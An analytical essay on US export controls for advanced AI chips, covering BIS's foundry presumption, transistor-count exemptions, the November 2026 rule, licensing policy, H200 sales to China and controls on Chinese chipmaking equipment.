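BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package below the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. But a chip with as much computing power per transistor as Nvidia's H100 reaches the 4,800 threshold in 3A090.a with only about 24 billion transistors.

Even much smaller chips can fall under 3A090.a through its second test, which requires a TPP of at least 1,600 and a high performance density. A chip that matched the H100 in TPP per transistor and performance density would meet this test with about 8 billion transistors. A package within the 30 billion transistor limit could also contain HBM, the fast memory that AI processors need.

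A chip that passes the transistor count is no longer presumed to fall under 3A090.a. If the foundry knows that the chip's actual performance is above the 3A090.a limits, it must still follow the licensing rules, but otherwise it could ship the chip in good faith.

Some evidence emerged in late 2026 that Chinese designers had benefited from this. A Reuters report in The Straits Times cites a source with direct knowledge who said some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. The chips may have been too weak to fall under 3A090.a, or stronger than the count suggested.

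In November 2026 BIS kept the transistor limit but narrowed whose chips could use it. Lowering the limit to about 8 billion transistors for everyone would have restricted ordinary phone processors. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, says its XRING O1 has 19 billion.

### A licence requirement borrowed from another rule

The presumption matters only if a 3A090.a chip needs a licence. In January 2025, the foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had created days earlier in the AI Diffusion Rule. The table published with the foundry rule mistakenly applied that requirement to all of 3A090 "except 3A090.a", the chips BIS meant to cover. BIS corrected the table in February.

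When BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear outside the agency whether the foundries' worldwide licence requirement had also been dropped. A foundry could argue that it no longer needed a licence under the foundry rule to send a controlled die to a little-known designer in Singapore, for example, even if the presumption still applied.

In a letter the House Select Committee on China published in August 2026, its chairman, John Moolenaar, said as far as the committee knew, foundries including TSMC had kept following the rule. But he warned that others might adopt the looser reading or use it as a defence against enforcement. He proposed that BIS either issue guidance, or repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries into section 744.23 of the EAR.

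BIS chose the second option in November. According to the National Law Review, section 744.23 now requires a foundry or OSAT to get a licence to ship a small-node 3A090.a chip to any destination if it is shipping for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. If a Singapore designer with neither status orders an AI processor of this kind for delivery to a data centre in France, the foundry needs a licence.

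If the designer is approved or authorised, the ordinary rules on destinations and end users apply. A foundry may also be able to send chips abroad for packaging under a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. The exception allows shipments for development, production or storage to private companies outside the D:5 countries and Macau, provided their headquarters and ultimate parents are also outside those places. In January 2025, BIS limited the exception's use for 3A090.a chips to those from approved or authorised designers. It kept the exception when it repealed the rest of the AI Diffusion framework.

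### The routes that BIS closed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule also stops foundries from using the transistor count for many designers. A designer loses paragraphs b and c if it is located in, or has an ultimate parent headquartered in, one of these places:

- a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, the EAR's lists for national security concerns, missile technology concerns and arms embargoes
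- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

Only the designer's own status can then overcome the presumption. If the designer has no qualifying status, the foundry must treat even a modest chip as a 3A090.a data-centre processor. The new worldwide requirement then applies, so delivering the chip to a third country does not avoid it.

The rules test the location of the designer and that of its ultimate parent separately, which can give odd results. Suppose a Californian design company has an ultimate parent in Singapore. Because of that parent, a foundry cannot use its own transistor count to overcome the presumption about the company's chip. But the company can still be authorised under the January 2025 criteria, which exclude companies with an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country but not those with one in Singapore, so its datasheet would be enough.

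The Bureau of Industry and Security said the change would give the US government "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. According to the National Law Review, a Chinese company could obtain computing power despite the earlier controls by renting chips abroad, having them diverted through another country, or designing its own and ordering them from a foreign foundry. The foundry provisions deal with the last of these.

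According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report for the Korean trade newspaper ETNews, the aim was to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and splitting their designs into chips under the transistor limit. The transistor count could not prevent this, because the limit applies to each package and a customer can put several packages on one circuit board.

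### The same order from five countries

The table uses the car-camera processor with 15 billion transistors again. TSMC makes and packages it in Taiwan, and its actual performance is far below the 3A090 limits. In each row, the designer and its ultimate parent are in the same country. The last column shows what happens if the designer orders a genuine 3A090.a processor instead.

| Designer | Own datasheet | TSMC's count | Camera chip | 3A090.a processor |
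|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Accepted if approved or authorised | Accepted | No licence | Ordinary rules if approved or authorised |
| Taiwan | Accepted if approved or authorised | Accepted | No licence | Ordinary rules if approved or authorised |
| Israel | Accepted only if approved | Unclear | Licence may be needed unless approved | Licence for any destination unless approved |
| Singapore | Accepted only if approved | Not accepted | Licence unless approved | Licence for any destination unless approved |
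| China | Not accepted | Not accepted | Licence | Licence |

"No licence" here means that 3A090.a does not require one. TSMC would still need a licence if, for example, the chip were going to a company on the Entity List.

A small American or Taiwanese company can order the camera chip without being on the approved list, either by becoming authorised or by having TSMC count the transistors. Its position is much the same as before November.

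An Israeli designer is worse off because Israel is outside Country Groups A:1 and A:5, the lists of mostly allied countries whose designers can be authorised. Holland & Knight single out Israel for this reason and expect immediate disruption for Israeli advanced-chip designers that are not already approved.

The outcome for an Israeli camera chip is less certain. Under the National Law Review's account, TSMC could not use its count because Israel is in Group D:4. But BIS describes the affected designers as those in "destinations which face a license requirement" for AI chips, and earlier chip rules exempted Israel from that requirement because it also belongs to A:6, a list of partner countries. If BIS has kept that exemption in the foundry provisions, TSMC can still use its count. A cautious foundry might hold the order until BIS confirms this.

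The Singaporean designer has lost the most relative to the risk its chip poses. On 18 November 2026, TSMC could clear the camera processor by multiplying two numbers. The next day, the same chip needed a licence unless the US government had approved the designer by name. BIS's first list of approved designers, published in January 2025, included no company headquartered in Singapore.

The Chinese designer cannot rebut the presumption with a datasheet or a transistor count, and it cannot apply for approved status. The foundry must therefore ask BIS for a licence, even for a chip whose performance alone would place it outside 3A090.

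### The pauses at TSMC and Samsung

The November rule took effect three days after BIS released it, which gave foundries little time to sort their orders. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS allowed a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way. That would not help a customer whose wafers were still in production, since an advanced chip typically spends about three months in the factory.

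On the day the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had suspended deliveries of some chips to Chinese customers while they applied for US licences. The report, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, relied on several people briefed on the matter. The suspensions also affected consumer electronics companies. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip unit. The Financial Times did not establish that Samsung had stopped shipments to ByteDance or Kunlun.

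The next day, Reuters reported that TSMC had halted orders at 16 nm and below. According to its two sources, affected Chinese designers can use the older 28 nm and 40 nm processes only if their chips neither use HBM nor need advanced packaging.

Those conditions go further than Note 1, whose presumption does not cover a planar 28 nm chip. TSMC may be trying to avoid supplying one part of a larger AI processor that someone else will assemble. Its guidance also requires closer checks on orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia.

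The checks on Taiwanese, American and Japanese intermediaries make sense because a foundry can still rely on datasheets from authorised designers there, and BIS does not have to vet those designers first. A front company in Taiwan that hid its Chinese parent could give a false address for that parent and a false TPP for the chip. The foundry might discover the lie, but Note 1 would not require it to count the transistors before relying on the datasheet.

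The Vanguard USA points out that coverage of Nikkei Asia's report, which also mentioned designers outside China, omitted how many shipments TSMC held and for how long. TSMC has not confirmed the pauses, so the evidence for them comes from unnamed sources. But three news organisations reported them separately, and one would expect a foundry that could no longer rely on its own count to pause shipments.

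An industry insider told the Financial Times that US officials would probably approve licences for consumer phone chips, but that the process could cause serious production delays. Approval seems reasonable for a chip like Xiaomi's XRING O1. Its neural processor performs 44 trillion operations a second, which at 8 bits gives a TPP of 352. The graphics cores add to this, but the total is still well below 1,600. Its 109-square-millimetre die, made on a 3 nm process, would have an area-based transistor count of about 22 billion, so before November TSMC could have cleared it under paragraph b by packaging it in Taiwan.

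### Why "all 16 nm chips" is wrong

Under Note 1, an authorised designer can provide its own figures, and a designer in a country that BIS has not excluded can still rely on a transistor count. Some reports made the November rule sound like a ban on decade-old chip technology. Tom's Hardware left out most of Note 1 when it wrote that foundries must assume 16 nm and 14 nm chips are "automatically classified" as controlled, and that designers need documents from an approved designer to avoid extra scrutiny.

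The article also said that having fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM would not be enough to clear a chip. That is true for an unapproved designer in China or Singapore, but not for one in Germany if the foundry or an approved OSAT packages the chip. The confusion may come from the reversed wording in paragraph d, which looks like an instruction to presume that small chips are controlled.

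Paragraphs b and c applied according to a chip's transistor count, whatever its intended use, so an AI chip below the limit could qualify but a very large consumer chip could not. The Financial Times report, as summarised in the Taiwanese news article *FT：台積電和三星電子暫停向陸客戶出貨部分晶片 手機品牌也受影響* (聯合新聞網), described BIS as removing an exemption for chips designed for phones and other uses outside AI. That is the practical result for Chinese customers. A lawyer briefed on the changes said that TSMC and Samsung now had to apply for licences for advanced consumer chips too.

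A licence requirement is not a ban, though it may still delay a customer's chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (30 November 2026) more accurately describes the change as narrowing the ways to overcome the presumption.

### Whether the net is too wide

BIS argues for a broad presumption because customers can easily lie. In January 2025, it said it had seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It placed most of the reporting duties on foundries because only a few companies can make these chips, while many more design or package them.

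BIS also expected the burden to be small. Designers in Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries bring in the "vast majority" of foundries' revenue, and most of them could continue without a licence. BIS estimated that the January rule would lead to 375 extra licence applications a year. It also predicted 1,704 new notifications and reports, taking 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That time estimate looks low for paperwork that includes checks on a customer's ownership and business.

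The estimate of 375 applications was also made when Chinese and South-East Asian designers could still use the transistor count. The number of additional applications now depends partly on whether one licence can cover a long production run. If foundries need a separate licence for each product, phone makers alone could add many.

Smaller companies have the strongest complaint. ETNews reports that the designers who used the transistor count were mainly small and medium-sized companies without approved status. A source told Nikkei Asia that the November rule would delay shipments to many chip developers and hurt start-ups in Asia. Korean packaging companies may lose business too. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean, counting Samsung, and their approval is less useful now that they cannot clear chips for designers in South-East Asia.

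SIA (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue, had proposed its exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors well before November. The arithmetic supports an exemption, though perhaps with a lower threshold. At the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip with 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of nearly 2,000, enough to fall under 3A090.a if its performance density is also high. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000 from 208 billion transistors, or 260 per billion. At that ratio, a chip would need fewer than about 6 billion transistors to stay below 1,600.

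A limit of 6 billion would still free many harmless products. A 50 mm² television chip made at 16 nm has a transistor count of about 1.5 billion, and even if it matched the B300's TPP per transistor, its TPP would be below 400. BIS could have kept the packaging checks for designers in Singapore or Brazil and given them this lower limit, instead of removing the count altogether. Front companies could still have ordered large numbers of tiny chips, but connecting enough of them to match one modern AI processor would be expensive and inefficient.

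Exempting chips below a minimum size would not cover phone processors such as Xiaomi's, which are too large. A licence requirement is easier to justify for these processors, because a chip of that size could hold a useful amount of AI computing power if its designer used the space that way. For now, a Singaporean company needs the same kind of approval for a television chip as for an AI processor.

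## Who receives permission, and on what conditions

To get permission for its television chip, the Singaporean company could ask BIS to approve it as a designer, which would also cover its later chips, or its foundry could apply for a licence. A Taiwanese competitor with authorised status needs neither. The hypothetical ban refers only to "authorisation", so its drafter would still have to decide who grants it, what an applicant must prove and how long officials may take to reply.

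| Form of permission | Who applies | Wait before shipping | Duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | The designer, once | Until a government committee agrees | Datasheet for each chip |
| Authorised designer | Nobody, until 31 December 2026 | Time to complete a vetting form | Quarterly reports by the foundry |
| Individual licence | Whoever ships the chips | 90 days in principle | Conditions in the licence |
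| Notified Advanced Computing exception | Whoever ships the chips | 25 days | Keep records |
| Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception | Nobody | None | Keep records |

### Approved designers

A company that wants approved status applies to BIS, and the End-User Review Committee decides whether to grant it. The committee has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes from the Treasury. It also decides which companies go on the Entity List.

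In the January 2025 foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the approved companies "reliable sources" for a chip's technical details. Young companies lack the long history of complying with export controls that the Bureau noted among some designers and packaging companies.

The first list had 33 designers. Most were large American companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple, and a few were less obvious, such as Boeing and the payments company Block, which designs chips for bitcoin mining. The list also included MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Sony of Japan and Infineon of Germany. The Straits Times reports that it includes no company from mainland China. Packaging companies apply to join the approved OSATs through the same committee.

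In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave designers more time to apply. It expected this to bring in 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers, which would take the first list to 53 names. These estimates look low given that TSMC alone has more than 500 customers, though many buy only older chips. BIS's estimate of about half an hour of paperwork per request also looks low.

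### Authorised designers and the December deadline

Until the end of 2026, a designer can become authorised without a decision from BIS. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be based in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also agree to provide information to the foundry, which the foundry will pass on to BIS.

The foundry does most of the work. It completes what Miller & Chevalier call a "Know Your Customer" vetting form and reports to BIS every quarter on what it makes for these designers. The first report was due on 31 May 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*.

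Once authorised status becomes temporary, only designers that have applied for approval will keep it, and only for 180 days after applying. The National Law Review's account of the November 2026 rule mentions no extension beyond 31 December, so that date appears to stand.

The April rule is ambiguous about whether new companies can apply after 2026. In its summary, BIS wrote that applications "must be received by December 31, 2026", which, read literally, would shut out any designer founded in 2027. BIS probably meant only that existing designers must apply by then to avoid a gap, since the amendment just replaced one date with another.

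Even on the generous reading, 180 days is short for a chip company. Suppose a Taiwanese start-up applies on 1 March 2027. Its authorised status ends on 28 August unless the committee approves the company first. Because production takes about three months, wafers started in mid-June might come out after the status has lapsed. The start-up would do better to apply when production begins, which leaves about three months for shipments. The time limit therefore gives companies a reason to delay applying, when a vetting scheme ought to encourage them to apply early.

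If the status lapses, TSMC can still use the transistor count to clear a small chip for the Taiwanese company, but a 3A090.a processor would need a licence for any destination. An American start-up that takes delivery at home would be less affected, because sending finished chips from Taiwan to the United States would not normally count as a reexport. The start-up could still have trouble if the dies had to be transferred to another party in Taiwan for packaging.

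Israeli designers cannot be authorised, so they do not get even the 180 days. This affects independent companies most. Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* notes that some big American chipmakers develop graphics processors in Israel, but Nvidia, Intel and AMD are on the approved list. An Israeli start-up with a similar product has to apply and wait.

### How officials decide on a licence

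If no status or exception covers a shipment, the company shipping the chips applies to BIS for an individual licence. BIS can refer the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval, conditions or denial. If they disagree, a committee chaired by a Commerce official takes up the case, and the chair decides. A department that objects can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the President.

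A 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to process a license application. Time spent waiting for more information from the applicant doesn't count, so a difficult case can take much longer.

In fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 license applications, taking an average of 38 days for each, and denied about 2% of them. These figures cover every kind of controlled export, and applications to send advanced chips to China usually take longer. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck, and an unnamed official told it that the backlog was the longest in more than thirty years. Miller & Chevalier found that processing slowed on average between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, partly because of staff turnover and a long government shutdown, but did not say by how many days. BIS received $44 million more for fiscal 2026, for enforcement and protecting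 sensitive technologies, and began hiring more staff, mainly agents and overseas officers.

The November 2026 rule adds to the workload by requiring data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies to obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. The government's target for deciding is also 90 days, so an operator could apply on the first day and still miss the deadline. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists the consequences for such an operator among the questions that BIS has left open.

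The result of an application depends heavily on the review policy, which varies by destination and buyer.

| Shipment of 3A090.a chips | Review policy |
|---|---|
| H200-class or weaker, from the United States to a user in China or Macau, with conditions | Case by case |
| Other shipments to D:5 countries, Macau or companies headquartered there | Presumption of denial |
| To Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Case by case |
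| To a data centre renting large volumes of computing power to Chinese companies | Case by case |
| To the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Presumption of approval |

A presumption can be overcome, but it determines which side has to make the argument. According to the National Law Review, BIS will consider three things for the five countries with a higher diversion risk: US security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. An applicant in Kuala Lumpur can do little about any of these. BIS has not explained what it will consider for data centres serving Chinese customers, according to Legal 500.

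The UAE's position is much better. Legal 500 reports that, under amendments BIS made in July 2026, a shipment there needs no licence if the recipient and every end user are on a list of pre-approved organisations.

The policies also treat a Chinese company differently depending on where it wants the chips. ByteDance can get case-by-case review if it asks for H200s for a data centre in China, but officials presume denial if it wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept this presumption in January 2026 without giving a reason. A reason is hard to find, since US officials can usually inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

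Other parts of the government sometimes write these policies for BIS. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury does not normally review chip licences.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The two licence exceptions for chips outside the data-centre market, Notified Advanced Computing and its no-notice counterpart, require a written purchase order, according to Mondaq. They cover only a small part of the trade in AI hardware.

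The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made exceptions much more important. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* paired its worldwide licence requirement with ways for low-risk buyers to avoid it. Globes describes three categories of countries: 18 exempt from the restrictions, about 150 in the middle, and a third group, including China and Russia, under a near-total embargo.

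Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) counts three new licence exceptions:

- Artificial Intelligence Authorization covered buyers in the most trusted countries.
- Low Processing Performance covered small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s.
- Advanced Compute Manufacturing is the exception that foundries may use when they send chips abroad for packaging.

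Larger orders in a middle country would have counted towards a national quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could have doubled its country's quota by signing a security agreement with Washington. Companies could also have applied for a special form of validated end user (VEU) status, and Globes reports that the national version would have let a company buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. The largest cloud companies could have built data centres outside the quotas if they kept at least half of their computing capacity in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one middle country.

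The quotas had one advantage over case-by-case review: buyers could see in advance how much was available. Most universities, hospitals and technology companies would have stayed below the limit for small orders. But Israeli buyers above that limit would have faced a queue for licences and a national ceiling, despite Israel's close relations with the United States. American companies would also have had to track which of about 150 quotas each sale counted against.

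Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, after protests from industry and partner governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster says there was a lack of clarity about the parts that repeated earlier BIS guidance.

In November 2026, BIS formally removed the country categories, the control on AI models' trained parameters, the first two exceptions and the VEU status for data centres. It kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing and the general VEU programme, which has also covered some chip factories in China.

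The replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule is stricter than the original for small buyers in the five newly controlled countries. Under the original, a Malaysian university could have bought a server with eight H100s without a licence. It now needs a licence because it has no American parent and most exceptions do not apply. A Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company can receive thousands of the same chips without a licence if the shipper reports the transactions each month.

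### Selling the H200 to China

The January 2026 policy for China has many more conditions. The H200 is well within the limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, but the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires the exporter to do the following:

- Report how many of the chips it has shipped to customers in the United States, and explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch.
- Certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced-node chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
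- Keep total shipments to China and Macau within 50% of the volume it has shipped for use in the United States.
- Describe how the Chinese customer will secure the chips and screen remote users, and list those users who are in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries.
- Have an independent laboratory in the United States confirm the chip's performance before export.

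The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. It chooses its own sample from each batch. TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Shanghai has to cross the Pacific to the United States and then back again.

The 50% cap keeps China behind the United States in each eligible product but still allows large exports. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China, a third of the combined total. Those 500,000 chips would have a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion, ten times the three-year quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given Israel.

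Because the cap is half of a chip's American sales, a chip sold only in China cannot qualify for case-by-case review, even if it is much weaker than chips that can. This excludes the H20, which Nvidia designed for China and which has 15% of the H200's TPP. BIS may have wanted this, because a chip that American companies also buy is harder to tailor to the limits.

Exporters promise not to delay American orders, but BIS lets them take account of "normal lead times" when deciding what counts as a delay. If every customer already waits nine months for an AI processor, that becomes the normal lead time, and Nvidia could divert some production to China without breaking its promise. The separate condition on foundry capacity is stricter, but outsiders would struggle to prove what TSMC would otherwise have made.

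The condition on remote users is probably the weakest, because the Chinese customer does the screening and BIS has few ways to check the results. BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

### The tariff and the deliveries

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The government collects this money through a 25% import duty, which Trump imposed on 14 January 2026. The duty applies to a narrow range of advanced chips, defined by TPP and memory bandwidth, that includes the H200. Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the duty falls mainly on chips passing through the United States to another country. Chips bound for China must be tested in the United States, so they go through American customs.

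Few sales followed at first. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for customers in China, but that the company had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether Beijing would allow the imports. Beijing reportedly gave its approval by March, and Nvidia had stopped shipping by November, so any deliveries came mostly in the months between. The Export Control Reform Act generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders must rely on the companies and the press for figures.

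### Charging for permission

The tariff replaced an August 2025 agreement under which Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, including the H20. Lawyers questioned that agreement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application. An import tariff avoids the most direct form of both objections, but a court could still ask whether a duty paid almost entirely on chips that will leave the country again is really a tax on imports.

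There is a reasonable economic case for charging. When the government lets only a few companies sell a scarce product, it gives them an unusually profitable market, and the public can fairly claim a share of the profits. If Nvidia imported 500,000 H200s at a declared value of $30,000 each, the duty would raise $3.75 billion. If Nvidia passed some of the cost on, Chinese buyers would get fewer chips for their money. A charge also allows sales to continue, which suits the view that American companies should keep supplying China.

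The security case is much weaker. The 25% charge does not make a chip any less useful for training a military model, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, argued in 2025 that putting a price on security concerns signaled to China and America's allies that the concerns were negotiable. The signal to allies matters because Washington has asked some of them to give up their own sales on security grounds. Miller & Chevalier also observe that the administration has made more use of export controls as a foreign policy tool, whereas before they mainly served national security.

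A charge is easiest to defend when officials would have approved the sale without it. Officials cannot use the 25% duty to decide which sales to approve, because the rate is the same whether the chips go to an online shop or to a company with military customers.

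## Controls on chipmaking equipment

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip abroad may be able to have one made at home. The hypothetical ban on unauthorised orders would do little to prevent this, because both the customer and the foundry would be in China. The United States and several allies therefore also control the machines a foundry needs, and in some cases spare parts and repairs.

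### How a factory builds each layer

A factory builds a chip in layers, and most layers go through the same cycle. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on top. After part of the coating washes away, an etching machine removes the film that the coating no longer protects. Inspection machines then look for defects and check that the new pattern lines up with the layer below.

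The lithography machine limits how close together the lines can be. Engineers estimate the limit for a single exposure with this formula:

smallest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture describes the range of angles over which the lens gathers light. The factor k depends on the factory's process and cannot go below 0.25. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and keep water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With a k of 0.28, their smallest pitch is 2 × 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 80 nm.

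Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and usually have a numerical aperture of 0.33. The same k gives a pitch of about 23 nm, though factories tend to stay closer to 30 nm in a single exposure.

Access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines is the tightest constraint on Chinese production of logic chips because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines have to guide it with mirrors in a vacuum. They generate the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. A rival would have to master all of this, whereas several companies already make good deposition and etching machines.

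ASML has never been able to ship an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government has barred such sales since 2019, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X, recounts that the first machine meant for China contained too little American content to fall under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so US officials instead pressed the Dutch government until the export licence lapsed.

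EUV matters much less for flash memory, because adding layers depends mainly on machines that can etch deep, narrow holes through the whole stack.

### Smaller features from older machines

SMIC has no EUV machines, but it can make lines closer together than 80 nm by patterning the same layer more than once. In self-aligned double patterning, a factory works like this:

1. It prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
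2. It coats them with a film and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line.
3. It removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for every line, at a pitch of 40 nm.
4. It uses the walls as a mask to etch the layer beneath.

If the factory treats the walls as new lines and repeats the process, it gets quadruple patterning and, in theory, a pitch of 20 nm.

In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process. The tightest wiring layer had a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is too small for double patterning but possible with quadruple patterning, since 4 × 32.5 is 130 nm. The next two layers had pitches of 38 and 40 nm, about as tight as double patterning allows.

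The method produces only regular parallel lines, so the factory needs more masks to cut them into a circuit, and it must align each mask to within a few nanometres. Every extra step can spoil some of the chips. If a factory added 34 steps and each ruined 2% of the remaining chips, it would lose about half of its output.

Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times in December 2026 put the yield (the share of usable chips on a wafer) at about 40% when factories use older machines this way, compared with the usual 80%. Such a factory has to process twice as many wafers for the same output, and each wafer also takes longer.

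I would treat the 40% figure with some caution because yield depends heavily on die size. In the simplest model, defects land at random across the wafer. If 40% of 600 mm² AI dies work, then about 81% of 140 mm² dies made with the same process would work, and 140 mm² is roughly the size of the Kirin 9030. A 40% yield could therefore come from a poor process or a fairly good one, depending on the die size.

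### How far SMIC has got

In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified the process as SMIC's N+3 and found it significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner measured its density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. TSMC began producing N6 in 2020, so SMIC was about five years behind on density when Huawei released the phone.

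SMIC's N+3 process is 38% less dense than the high-density version of Intel's 18A, even though its wiring is more tightly spaced. N+3 has a tightest metal pitch of 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors, which are made on 18A. Density also depends on the size of the transistors and the other wiring layers, so this pitch alone makes N+3 look more advanced than it is.

The Kirin 9030 also uses a lot of power. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work with 1 watt. Some of this gap is due to Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's process.

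Analysts disagree about whether SMIC can shrink its transistors further. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein told Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. Ahmad and Wagner think a successor to N+3 could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre without EUV, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process, but at a higher cost and with less margin for error. Both views may be partly right if such a process is possible but not worth using in production.

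Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, and its roadmap reaches 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031. That figure includes the transistors in all the layers above a given area. Counted the same way, AMD's MI450X reaches about 460 million in 2026.

As of August 2026, SMIC was the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. That may change, because Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group. Equipment suppliers would then have to consider a second company's factories when complying with the controls.

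SMIC's revenue is a poor guide to its advanced production. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026. But SMIC's co-chief executive cited faster-than-expected growth in power, memory and controller chips, and many chips of these kinds use older nodes.

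### Listing the machines

The US rules list some machines that need a licence for export to China, whoever the buyer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had trouble describing these machines, as it had with DRAM. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the October 2022 list after companies pointed out that some entries were too broad and others too narrow. One entry covered machines for depositing tungsten that factories had used at 90 nm and larger nodes for more than twenty years, so BIS narrowed it. Another covered electroplating with cobalt but missed electroless plating, which does the same job, so BIS added it.

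The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to the rest of Country Group D:5.

For lithography, the US list uses a version of the formula above with k set at 0.25, and it covers DUV machines that can make features of 45 nm or less. For an immersion machine, the formula gives 193 × 0.25 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, so the machine meets this part of the test. With the k of 0.35 that international lists have used, the result would be 50 nm and the machine would not meet it.

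The entry also has a test for overlay, which is how accurately the machine places one pattern on top of another. Repeated patterning depends on this accuracy. The entry covers machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less, and also those with an error between 1.5 and 2.4 nm.

In 2023, BIS removed the de minimis allowance for machines in the second of these ranges, so a foreign-made machine bound for an advanced-node factory could fall under US law if it contained even a small American part. The allowance still applied if the exporting country had its own export controls on the machine. In September 2024, ASML said that the Dutch government, which had updated its controls, would take over licensing of two such models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the US.

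### Checking the factory

A list can't deal with ordinary equipment that works on both old and new nodes, so the EAR also has an end-use control, in section 744.23. A supplier needs a licence to send anything subject to the EAR, including basic parts such as screws, if it knows that a factory in China will use the item to make chips in a building where advanced-node chips are produced. If the supplier doesn't know whether the factory makes advanced-node chips, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment and certain other semiconductor items.

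Suppose a company runs a 28 nm line and a 14 nm line in the same building. Its supplier needs a licence for every machine, including those meant only for the 28 nm line. If the company moves the 14 nm line across the road, the supplier may be able to sell unlisted machines to the first building without a licence, provided the company, unlike SMIC, is not on the Entity List.

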